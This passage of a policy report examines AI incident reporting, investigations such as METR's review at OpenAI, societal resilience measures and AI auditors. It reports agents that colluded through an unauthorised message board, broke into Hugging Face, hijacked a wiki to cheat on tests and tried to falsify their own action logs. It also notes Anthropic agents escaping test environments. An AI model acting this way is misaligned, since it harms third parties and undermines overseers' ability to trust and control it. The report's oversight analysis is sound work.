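### Why a count of reports is not a rate

Incident reports can rise while incidents fall if a larger share of incidents is reported. Suppose a regulator receives 40 reports one year and 80 the next. If the 40 represent 20% of all incidents and the 80 represent 50%, incidents fell from 200 to 160.

To calculate the incident rate, the regulator also needs to know how much people used AI. If use grew from 10 million sessions to 20 million, the rate fell from 20 incidents per million sessions to 8. A minister who saw only the number of reports might conclude that AI had become twice as dangerous, when incidents per session had fallen by 60%.

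A rise in reported incidents does not necessarily mean that more incidents occurred. Australia's audit office, ANAO, cites 1,113 data breaches reported by businesses and government agencies in 2024, up from 893 in 2023. The privacy commissioner took the trend as a sign that the threat was unlikely to diminish. That may be right, but organisations may also have become better at detecting breaches or more willing to admit them. Reports of AI incidents will probably rise in 2027, when New York's reporting duty begins, even if AI systems behave as they did in 2026.

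Regulators can estimate what share of incidents goes unreported by comparing two lists. Say a regulator has reports of 80 incidents, an independent database has 60, and 30 appear in both. The regulator has heard of half the incidents in the database. If it has also heard of half of all other incidents, its 80 reports cover half of a total of 160. The method assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to appear on the other. But dramatic incidents tend to reach both, so the true total is probably higher.

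### What newspapers notice

The best-known public databases depend heavily on journalists or volunteers. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor automatically searches reputable news outlets, which it selects by web traffic. The AI Incident Database, run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts reports of harms and near harms, and people review each report before adding it.

Journalists prefer events that are sudden, unusual and easy to explain. Suppose that in one year AI contributes to ten fatal accidents and wrongly stops 1,000 people's benefits. If the press covers 60% of the accidents and 2% of the benefit cases, a database built from press reports will contain six fatal accidents and 20 stopped benefits. Fatal accidents would make up 23% of the database but only 1% of the incidents. Countries with few reporters, or whose languages the database's software handles badly, will also look safer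 than they are. Slow harms hardly appear because they have no date to report.

The monitor's severity grades reinforce this bias because they mostly concern physical harm. Perset and colleagues expect open submissions to make the monitor's data more representative. These submissions may add some of the missing cases, but they will come only from people who have heard of the monitor and know that an AI system was involved.

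Journalists can also uncover incidents that a company has not disclosed. In September 2026, Reuters reported that a swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year and used it to cheat during tests. According to Satter, the Reuters reporter, OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Fortune (2026) notes that the company confirmed the incident only after the Reuters story, which quoted unnamed employees saying executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and said such incidents called for more transparency. A database based on news coverage would not have included the incident until those employees spoke to a reporter.

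### METR at OpenAI

The Hugging Face break-in has had a much fuller public investigation than the wiki incident. The break-in began with a test of hacking skills on 8 July 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know at the time that its agents were attacking another company, although Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes earlier signs of trouble. In late July, OpenAI agreed to let outsiders examine what the agents had done.

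METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. The team interviewed nine researchers and received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning. It could request more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly or question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted.

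OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had received tasks that faults in the test made impossible, and began looking for ways to cheat. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked, whereas early accounts, such as one in The Decoder, said that they had wanted to steal the answers.

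The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, all of them small experiments that were easy to spot. METR found no successful large-scale falsification but could not rule it out. Such records would be much less useful to future investigators if agents could edit them. Because the test was designed to measure hacking rather than deception, a lawyer could argue that SB 53's deception trigger applied. OpenAI could reply that a few small experiments did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe.

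The team had too much material to read, so it relied for most of the analysis on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR caught several of the agents' mistakes and noticed that they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were studying. One failed to state that an obviously malicious act was malicious. METR saw no sign of deliberate lying but wasn't confident that it would have noticed. A model from another developer would have been more independent, although it might have had some of the same weaknesses.

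OpenAI controlled the scope too. METR agreed to answer seven questions, mostly about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. It did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's internal investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat, and it did not study how the behaviour arose in training. For that, the public has mainly OpenAI's own account. Axios reports that the company found its training may have accidentally rewarded agents for getting around obstacles by unintended means. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also states that the guardrails it uses in its products would have flagged the attack as unsafe, which suggests that its internal test lacked an important protection.

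OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR states that, except where the report says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. That is a stronger assurance than METR could give about its later review of research at Anthropic. OpenAI also supplied more data when METR said the first set was incomplete. The two later visits led METR to revise and expand its findings considerably, which is good evidence that early access is worth having even when the first data are poor.

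Public officials had less success. In August, a group of state attorneys general asked OpenAI for all its material on the break-in and on any earlier intrusions by its models (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). In Congress, Representative Casar complained that the company had pointed him to published reports instead of releasing the logs he had requested.

Accounts of the victims also changed. On 29 July, Hugging Face updated its report to make clear that the attack had not compromised the infrastructure of Modal, a cloud company whose customer's system the agents had used, according to Fortune (2026). Because Hugging Face made the change quietly, anyone who had copied the earlier version into a database could easily have missed it and continued to list Modal among the companies hacked. Incident databases therefore need dated versions and a way to notify people who have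 used an entry that has changed.

### Would a standing investigation body do better?

METR has proposed that AI companies systematically log incidents in which agents misbehave and investigate the most serious ones in depth. The Decoder reports that METR would ideally have independent researchers carry out these investigations, or at least review them. The proposal would produce more evidence than companies publish now, but a company could still decide which researchers to invite and what to show them.

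In US aviation, by contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aircraft accidents and is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines.

| | METR at OpenAI | NTSB after an air accident |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the investigation | OpenAI, by agreement with METR | The board, under a legal duty |
| Who sets the scope | OpenAI and METR | The board |
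| Access to evidence | What OpenAI provides | Legal powers to inspect, take evidence and issue subpoenas |
| Control over publication | OpenAI may remove non-public information | The board publishes its findings, within legal limits on confidential material |
| What happens to recommendations | Outside the agreed scope | The transport department must reply, but need not agree |

The NTSB relies on manufacturers and airlines for technical help because they know their equipment best. They can help gather facts but can't take part in the board's analysis. A board that investigates AI incidents could use a developer's engineers in the same way.

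Copying the rest would be harder. An air crash is obvious and has a known location, while OpenAI took weeks to discover that one of its agents had entered a government website. A board would have to define which events it investigates, and the Medicare case shows that a minimum number of deaths would be a poor test. It would need the power to order companies to preserve models and records, perhaps within hours. METR's experience suggests it would also need a lot of computing power and staff who can check AI analysts' findings.

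A permanent body could examine the organisations behind an incident as well as the technology. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on the history of disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* to identify six lessons that organisations keep failing to learn. They underestimate risks, reward growth over safety, work in a constant rush and suppress bad news. They also assume that safe parts make a safe system, and push responsibility onto operators or users.

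Before the *Challenger* launch, engineers warned that cold weather raised the risk of failure, but because of pressure at NASA and its contractor, the launch went ahead. Kroll and colleagues call it "normalization of deviance" when organisations come to accept a fault because it has not yet caused visible harm. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI, where researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. An investigator with a wider remit could ask who knew this, whether anyone had the authority to stop the tests, and what consequences they would have faced for doing so.

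The paper's cases are all failures, so they can't show how often organisations with the same faults avoid disaster. Almost any large company would look rushed and badly informed after a catastrophe. The six lessons are more useful as questions for an investigator than as a way to predict which developer will have the next accident.

### Candour and confidentiality

Companies and their employees may report less if every admission is publicized. METR acknowledges that a similar concern, about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, influenced its judgement calls when drafting, editing and redacting its report, though it stands by its conclusions. A board with legal powers would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

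Aviation offers good evidence that confidentiality increases reporting. In 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The FAA set up a national reporting programme and in 1976 put the space agency NASA, which couldn't suspend a pilot's licence, in charge of receiving reports. Except in cases of accidents or crimes, NASA removes names before it shares a report, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports them within ten days.

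In 2001, Denmark's parliament passed a law that gave pilots and air traffic controllers who reported incidents confidentiality and protection from punishment, except for gross negligence or sabotage. Naviair, the country's air traffic control company, received about 15 reports in the year before the law and 980 in the first year under it. The increase was far too large to reflect a rise in danger, so controllers must have been leaving most incidents unreported before the law.

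More reports give aviation investigators far more chances to find a problem before it kills someone, though they don't prove that reporting reduced accidents, since aviation has become safer for many other reasons. AI developers could benefit from sharing reports in a similar way. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's agents have also escaped test environments to cheat on tasks, so one company's near miss may well be a warning to the others.

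No-blame reporting systems mainly protect individuals, whose interests differ from those of the AI company they work for. An engineer who reports a failed safeguard needs protection from dismissal, while the company may only want to avoid embarrassment. Kroll and colleagues recommend investigating failures to improve the system rather than relying mainly on blaming individuals, but they also want clear accountability for decisions. No-blame reporting is therefore no reason to excuse a company that hides a serious incident, and regulators can penalize the company while still protecting its staff.

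Employees could report near misses to a confidential service that publishes anonymised lessons, as NASA does. But when an AI system has broken into someone else's computers or hurt someone, the people affected need prompt notice that names the developer. Services Australia, for example, could not start repairing its website until OpenAI wrote to it, and a yearly anonymised summary would not have helped.

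## Measuring how well a society can withstand harm

OpenAI's warning about the Medicare breach took nine days to get from a public mailbox to Australia's national cybersecurity officials. The delay depended on how one agency handled its email, not on the AI agent's abilities, so the same agent would have been less dangerous in a country that passed on such warnings faster.

Differences in how quickly countries patch software and recover from attacks can add up. Imagine that a new model finds a flaw in software that hospitals use, and the software's maker publishes a patch to fix it. Countries E and F have 200 hospitals each. By the time criminals start exploiting the flaw, 180 hospitals in country E have installed the patch, but only 80 in country F. The criminals shut down a quarter of the unpatched hospitals, which means five in E and 30 in F. Hospitals in E have good backups and recover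 in two days, while those in F take ten. Country E loses ten days of hospital service and country F loses 300, although the model, the flaw and the criminals are the same.

### Why limits on models lose force

Governments could try to keep such a model away from criminals, but *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that this becomes less effective as AI spreads. It cites an estimate that OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3. A regulator that wanted to control every model above a fixed level of ability would have to supervise more developers each year, and eventually perhaps private individuals.

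Safeguards also fail. Some developers release models without any, and thieves can steal a model its developer meant to keep private. Strict limits make models less useful to some people, such as medical researchers who need to discuss viruses.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that open-weight models are an estimated three to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If the leading developers restrict a dangerous ability, hospitals may have less than a year before anyone can download a model that has it. The restriction is still worthwhile, mainly because it gives hospitals time to prepare.

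Bernardi and colleagues call this preparation *adaptation*, which means reducing the expected harm from AI without changing which abilities developers create or how widely those abilities spread. A society can *avoid* a harmful use by making it harder or riskier to attempt, for instance through international agreements to prosecute cyberterrorists. It can *defend* itself so that an attempt fails, perhaps by using AI to find and patch software flaws before attackers exploit them. It can also *remedy* the damage from a successful attack, with backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the electricity grid. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to keep identifying risks, choosing responses and checking whether those responses work.

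### Three capacities

The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework (SCAF), by Gandhi and colleagues, is a method for measuring how well prepared a country is. An assessor first defines the concepts to measure, and then chooses indicators for each. SCAF has three main concepts:

- *Vulnerability* covers background conditions such as heavy reliance on digital services.
- *Coping capacity* covers the resources for responding and recovering immediately after a shock, such as an emergency response team.
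- *Adaptive capacity* covers policies that reduce the risk over years, such as training more security specialists. It includes changes that transform a whole system, for example AI tools that repair government software on a large scale.

Gandhi and colleagues suggest measuring the indicators with questionnaires for local officials or regional experts, existing statistics, or a combination of these. Officials know which plans exist but have a reason to present them favourably. The questionnaire's design also matters. An OECD (2026) questionnaire for governments on AI policy combines "No" and "Don't know" in one box, so a reader can't tell whether a policy is missing or the official didn't know. It also has a box for policies already implemented, which doesn't show whether they work.

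### Indicators for a cyberattack

The table lists some of SCAF's indicators for cyberattacks and ways each could mislead. GitHub is a website where programmers store and share code.

| Indicator | Capacity | What it is a proxy for | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the internet and online banking | Vulnerability | Reliance on digital services | It doesn't show how many services share one supplier |
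| Share of businesses that had a cyber incident | Vulnerability | Quantity of attacks | It rises when businesses get better at noticing attacks |
| Incident tracking and response | Coping | Speed of detection and recovery | A response team may exist but hear of attacks late |
| Number of developers on GitHub | Coping | Supply of security staff | Most programmers are not security specialists |
| Patch adoption rate | Coping | How long known flaws stay open | A good average can hide a few unpatched hospitals |
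| Use of recommended security practices | Adaptive | Long-term protection against attacks | Organisations may comply only on paper |

Patch adoption is most directly linked to the hospital example, but how well a given patching speed protects hospitals depends on how fast attackers work. Suppose hospitals take 20 days to install a patch. If criminals need 30 days to exploit a newly published flaw, the hospitals are safe with ten days to spare. If AI cuts the criminals' time to three days, the same hospitals are exposed for 17 days, even though they patch as quickly as before.

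AI can also increase the number of patches. Casper and Mindermann report that new models have raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. A hospital's technical staff might keep up with ten patches a month but not with 110. A country therefore needs to update this indicator often and compare it with the latest evidence on what models can do.

### The Australian prototype

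Gandhi and colleagues tried SCAF on Australia, using public data on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological attacks. Australia doesn't develop frontier models, but it depends heavily on foreign technology. In July 2024 a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike disrupted the country's banks, airlines, police and media, and cost more than a billion Australian dollars.

The cyber data were mixed. About 97% of Australians used the internet, and 30.5% of businesses with at least ten employees had experienced a cyberattack, compared with an OECD average of 19.5%. In a business survey, 70% reported taking preventive measures, but only 15% of government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. Australia has 1.8 million developers on GitHub, or roughly one for every 15 residents, which is too high to approximate the number of security staff. The prototype has no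 figure for patch adoption.

The team concluded that Australia could improve in four areas: medical stockpiles and supply chains, screening and training for chemical and biological threats, security practices across government, and the cybersecurity workforce. The evidence on the workforce is thin. The paper relies on the share of bodies that meet security requirements, which could be low because of old equipment or inattention rather than a shortage of staff.

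Gandhi and colleagues didn't calculate an overall score because they wanted to explore practical problems such as missing data. A score would also have required them to decide how to weight each indicator. The hardest problem was the lack of a baseline, since they had not defined what a resilient country would look like or collected the same data elsewhere. Australia's 15% compliance would be alarming if similar governments reached 60%, but even if they reached only 10%, Australia could still be in danger.

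Many of the sources were international rankings, which partly filled this gap but could be misleading. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, put Australia in its top "role-modelling" tier for cybersecurity in 2024, the same year that 85% of government bodies fell short of their own requirements. The Global Health Security Index ranked Australia second in the world for its oversight of potentially dangerous research, but Australia scored only 50% and did not require companies to screen synthetic DNA before selling it.

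That health index dates from 2021, before today's AI systems existed. Other country data are also old. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) uses the International Monetary Fund's AI preparedness scores, which were retrieved in October 2026 but describe 2023. These scores also measure readiness to adopt AI, and a country that adopts it quickly may become more vulnerable to its failures.

One entry in the Australian table has a different weakness. It records that Claude graded the country's plan for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents B minus against a NATO standard, but doesn't give the reasons. Another assessor couldn't tell whether the plan or the grading was at fault.

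### Testing the indicators

SCAF's categories overlap, as Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge. For example, they count hospital beds under vulnerability, but beds also help a country cope with an emergency, so an assessor who added up the categories could count them twice. The team considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would occur if society did nothing. This would have separated vulnerability from coping capacity more clearly, but they decided it would be too hard to measure. The categories also changed as the work developed. An earlier abstract of theirs used "resilience capital" and "transformation potential" in place of coping and adaptive capacity.

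A bigger weakness is that the team had no AI shock to check the indicators against. The Medicare breach later provided a small test. The prototype lists among Australia's strengths a national centre that responds to cyber incidents around the clock and a platform that shares threat data in seconds or less. Neither helped while OpenAI's warning was in another agency's mailbox. The breach makes the finding about poor security practices in government more plausible, but one case can't validate it.

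An event that hit many countries at once, such as the CrowdStrike failure, would allow a fairer test. Researchers could score countries using data from before the failure, then check whether those with higher scores recovered faster. AI didn't cause the failure, but hospitals and airports needed many of the same backups they would need after an AI-enabled attack.

Even accurate indicators can measure preparation for the wrong event. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026). Britain could have scored well on readiness for influenza, but its plans did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19, so its response was ineffective.

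Mengesha and colleagues therefore propose rating what a government can do across a wide range of scenarios, without first deciding which are most likely. For a scenario in which a model copies itself to rented computers, assessors would ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, and whether it could legally order the computers' owner to shut them down. In a pilot, the team rated only 13 of 65 government capabilities, each at most twice, so the results are tentative. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If that finding holds, a high average score could be misleading, since a country with 11 of the 12 might still fail.

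Gandhi and colleagues describe SCAF as a preliminary input to planning. It captures a single moment, and nobody yet knows how much each factor matters or how they interact. They also call their choice of indicators provisional and want the people exposed to a risk to help decide what to measure.

### What governments and institutes have done since

Britain's 2026 National Capabilities Assessment covered all 23 of the government's emergency response capabilities and included red-teaming for the first time. The assessment isn't specific to AI, but Mengesha and colleagues consider it the only current way Britain could prepare for a sudden AI crisis, because the official risk register treats AI as a chronic problem. They found no body responsible for working out what such a crisis would require across departments.

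The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published another recent assessment, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). It used 22 indicators of readiness to govern frontier AI, rather than SCAF, to assess 24 countries from public information up to the end of August. Most countries were relatively strong in institutions and organisation but weaker in testing, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% (at most seven countries) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Emergency response and international exercises also lagged.

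The World Internet Conference warns against reading the results as a ranking. The results mainly describe laws, institutions and procedures. A country could do well in these areas and still have hospitals that run unpatched software, so the assessment would complement SCAF's indicators but couldn't replace them.

International experts now pay more attention to resilience. Casper and Mindermann write that it has become one of four main areas of AI safety research because growing misuse and malfunctions show that prevention alone is not enough. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the International AI Safety Report of February 2026 recommended stronger critical infrastructure, tools for detecting AI-generated content, and institutions that can respond to new threats.

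Recommendations don't show how much anyone is spending. Bernardi and colleagues cite an early investment, made before May 2024, in which two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, funded work to protect infrastructure before AI tools for finding flaws became widespread. They also cite an OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation. Governments could publish a similar figure for AI, which would show whether budgets match the new emphasis on resilience.

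### Who bears the burden

If AI makes cyberattacks cheaper, hospitals may reasonably ask why they should pay for better defences. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges the objection that talk of resilience makes new technology seem inevitable and leaves others to adjust to it.

One proposed use of SCAF partly supports this objection. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that a model's offensive cyber abilities might deserve less priority in a country that is resilient to attack. Taxpayers who funded better hospital security could then save a developer the cost of stronger safeguards. Attacks also cross borders, so criminals could use a model released with weaker safeguards in country E to shut down hospitals in country F. But the framework can also benefit the public, since Gandhi and colleagues suggest that low resilience could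 lead a developer to make its model refuse more requests.

Simons and colleagues respond by applying SCAF to companies that deploy AI agents. They use 16 indicators, such as whether users can stop an agent quickly and whether the company discloses incidents. As a trial, they searched 21 public Microsoft documents for 306 keywords and kept 142 relevant passages. The documents covered security products and tests of agents' abilities well. They covered emergency shutdown, remedies for people harmed and disclosure of incidents less thoroughly, and firm commitments in these areas could conflict with the company's commercial interests. Because a company may do more or less than it publishes, Simons and colleagues don't treat this as a verified assessment. They suggest checking whether companies that cover more of the indicators have fewer or less serious incidents.

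The best reply to the objection is that hospitals need protection regardless of who created the danger. Bernardi and colleagues also present adaptation as an addition to limits on models, not a substitute. Measuring a hospital's defences doesn't settle who should pay for them. A government could charge developers part of the cost, and could use records of the extra patches and staff hospitals needed after a new model appeared to help set the amount.

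## Who carries out the evaluations

A hospital can count its own unpatched computers, but it needs someone else to check a developer's claim that an AI agent is safe to connect to them. Public institutes, regulators, private auditors, universities and charities all do some of this checking. Four properties help compare them. *Access* is what an evaluator can examine, from the public version of a chatbot to the developer's training records. *Expertise* is the ability to interpret that material. *Independence* means that nobody with a stake in the result can influence it through money, appointments or control over publication. *Legal power* is the authority to demand access or act on a finding.

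Few evaluators have all four. A former employee of a developer may know where to look but still own shares in the company. A regulator may have the right to demand documents but no staff who can interpret them.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

AISI's role is advisory. In an answer from April, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister said it builds an evidence base on AI's risks to inform government decisions. It also works with developers to assess their safeguards and suggest improvements. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests and with attracting top technical staff although companies pay more. Several other national institutes, including the American one, use Inspect, AISI's free software for running tests.

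AISI's access to models is less secure than its expertise, because no law requires developers to show it anything. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, Politico reported in September 2026 that the White House had asked leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had completed their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. If it normally had three weeks with a model before release, a 17-day delay would leave it four days, which might be enough to repeat standard tests but hardly enough to design new ones.

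British politicians have discussed firmer arrangements for some time. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* records an earlier government promise to give AISI a basis in law. The plan aimed to strengthen AISI's *voluntary* work with developers, so it would not necessarily have let AISI require them to provide a model.

In October 2026, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the British government proposed an addition to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's safety framework, including the lack of legal powers over model access and of independent checks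 on safety claims. The committee, a group of MPs who scrutinise the government, pointed out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that a company will act when its own safety assessment differs from the public one.

On 6 December, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports his warning that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone. His position doesn't strictly contradict the October proposal, since a government can have the power to inspect without requiring a test of every model, but it suggests that ministers would use such a power cautiously.

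Supporters of legislation can point to the September episode and argue that AISI lost its access overnight because it had no right to it. Opponents can reply that a British law would not have removed the pressure from Washington, and that a developer facing conflicting demands from two governments might release its model in Britain later. The stronger argument for a law is that it would give developers more to lose by refusing access, but how much more depends on how much they want British customers.

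Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI rely less on early access. They suggest that it help private testing firms become trusted providers, and that it set requirements for evaluators that work on critical infrastructure. Britain's national accreditation service could then certify firms that met those requirements. This would suit the hospital, which needs someone to test an agent on a network like its own. But the proposal would also take AISI beyond its present remit and could overstretch its staff.

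### The American and European bodies

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, within the Department of Commerce. In October 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It can't compel access either, but developers have given it substantial access voluntarily. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that evaluators can measure capabilities that refusals would otherwise hide. Its agreements with developers also allow testing in classified settings.

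The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the centre's pre-release evaluations concentrate on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. A government that wanted to know about emotional dependence or the loss of skills among hospital staff would need another evaluator.

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) says that one of the centre's directors, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly pushed out after four days. His successor resigned within months, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and the head of NIST is now also acting director. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC, that the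 White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Outsiders can't judge who is right while the centre's results remain unpublished.

Part of the work has also moved to security agencies. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, set up a classified, voluntary assessment of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) helps set the standard and makes the final decision on which models meet it. Developers are then asked to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that outsiders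 with the right expertise could not catch a mistake.

The government finalised its framework for these voluntary tests in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government later declined to produce key documents after a freedom of information lawsuit. There is good reason to keep hacking tests secret, since attackers could learn from them, but much less reason to hide the rules on who decides and what happens when a model does badly.

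The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal position. It can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models on the European market, evaluate the models and require changes. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules only since August 2026, so there is little experience of how well it will enforce them. The Office also can't use its powers under the AI Act to investigate harms that involve neither the Act's duties nor its definition of systemic risk.

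| | UK AISI | US CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Voluntary, often before release | Voluntary, often before release and sometimes without safeguards | Can demand documents and access to models |
| Expertise | Strong technical staff and widely used testing software | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but a small budget and several departures | Own staff, and can appoint outside experts |
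| Independence | Within a government department; relies on developers' goodwill | Within the Department of Commerce; staff asked to report informally to the White House | Within the European Commission |
| Power over developers | None | None | Can require changes, restrict a model and impose fines |

### What a private audit would cover

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that private organisations should do most of the auditing, under public supervision. An auditor would use deep but secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. Governments would set minimum standards, supervise the auditors and punish negligent ones, as they do with the firms that audit company accounts.

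The main argument for this division is that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, and adapt slowly to new technology. AISI is a partial counterexample, though few governments have spent as much. Brundage and colleagues also want to avoid concentrating power over AI oversight in one institution, and CAISSI's silence this year strengthens that argument. However, several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that evaluate AI or might sell such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions.

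The audits would cover four categories of risk. *Intentional misuse* includes cyberattacks, weapons development and fraud. *Unintended system behaviour* ranges from an agent permanently deleting important files to one resisting human control. *Information security* covers sabotage and the theft of models or users' data. *Emergent social phenomena* are harms that arise from people's interactions with AI without a malicious user or an obvious malfunction. They include emotional dependence, psychosis linked to chatbot use, and encouragement of self-harm.

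| Risk category | Developers' own policies | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | Partly covered | Partly covered | Covered |
| Unintended system behaviour | Partly covered | Partly covered | Covered |
| Information security | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Emergent social phenomena | Partly covered | Not covered | Partly covered |

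The last row matters most for the chatbot that gives bad advice to people in crisis. An auditor checking only compliance with the two American laws could ignore it. Under the broader proposal, the auditor would ask whether the developer measures such conversations, what its classifier's error rates are, and who can order a change when the figures get worse.

Brundage and colleagues tested their list against the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database. The list covered all of them except those that did not involve frontier AI, such as self-driving taxi incidents, and those that did little harm. This is reassuring about sudden events, but the database contains few slow harms, so the comparison was unlikely to reveal any that the list had missed.

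The proposal deliberately leaves out several slow harms: the gradual loss of skills, wider economic change, and a society's growing vulnerability to power cuts as it comes to depend on AI. Audits work best when an auditor can link a harm to something a particular company did or failed to do. If nurses across a country forgot how to calculate doses by hand, every developer might still pass its audit, so national statistics and skills tests would have to detect the problem.

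### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs) because audits that reach the same verdict can deserve very different amounts of trust. The levels grade how much confidence a reader should have in an audit's conclusions. A high level does not mean that the model is safe, since a thorough audit could find that a company is dangerous.

| Level | Access needed | What an auditor could conclude | Feasible now? |
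|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited non-public information, much of it chosen or supplied by the company | Whether a particular system appears to have the properties claimed for it, assuming that the company's information is right | Yes; it matches the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information about both systems and the organisation | Whether the company's wider safety practices support its claims, with less reliance on its own statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
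| AAL-3 | Deeper access across the company's systems, processes and risks | Much the same, with fewer untested assumptions, though a serious deception could still go unnoticed | No |
| AAL-4 | Enough to check independently everything that could change the conclusion | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | No |

Suppose a developer says its safeguards catch 99% of requests for help with cyberattacks. At AAL-1, an auditor might run tests on the system and review the developer's own report. At AAL-2, the auditor could also interview engineers, read internal records and find out whether managers had overruled the safety team to meet a launch date.

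Ruling out deception is much harder. The auditor would need to know that customers receive the model it tested, and that the company hasn't hidden bad results or trained another model in secret. Records of how the company used its computers might reveal an undisclosed training run, but a deceptive company might falsify those too. Brundage and colleagues call for research and pilot projects to make the two highest levels possible.

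METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk has been counted among the first AAL-1 audits. Most outside assessments do not meet that standard. As of December 2025, most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, worked under confidential contracts and examined a model once. Few looked at how a company makes safety decisions.

A one-off audit goes out of date quickly because developers keep changing their products. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and want the conclusion to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. An auditor might review a company's management once a year, monitor its public systems automatically, and return after a serious incident or a new release. The company could correct factual errors in the auditor's draft report but could not change the conclusions. The public might see only a summary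 or an edited version, while the company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would receive the full report. Sending the full report to a regulator would let at least one outside body check conclusions that rest on secret evidence, like those of METR's review at Anthropic.

### California's two laws

California has begun to regulate auditors before requiring anyone to use them. It adopted two laws in 2026, which Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, summarises. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of *independent verification organisations*, private bodies that the state approves to audit AI. It should work roughly as follows:

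1. By 1 May 2027, the state has to produce criteria for designating these organisations.
2. Organisations that meet the criteria can receive the state's approval.
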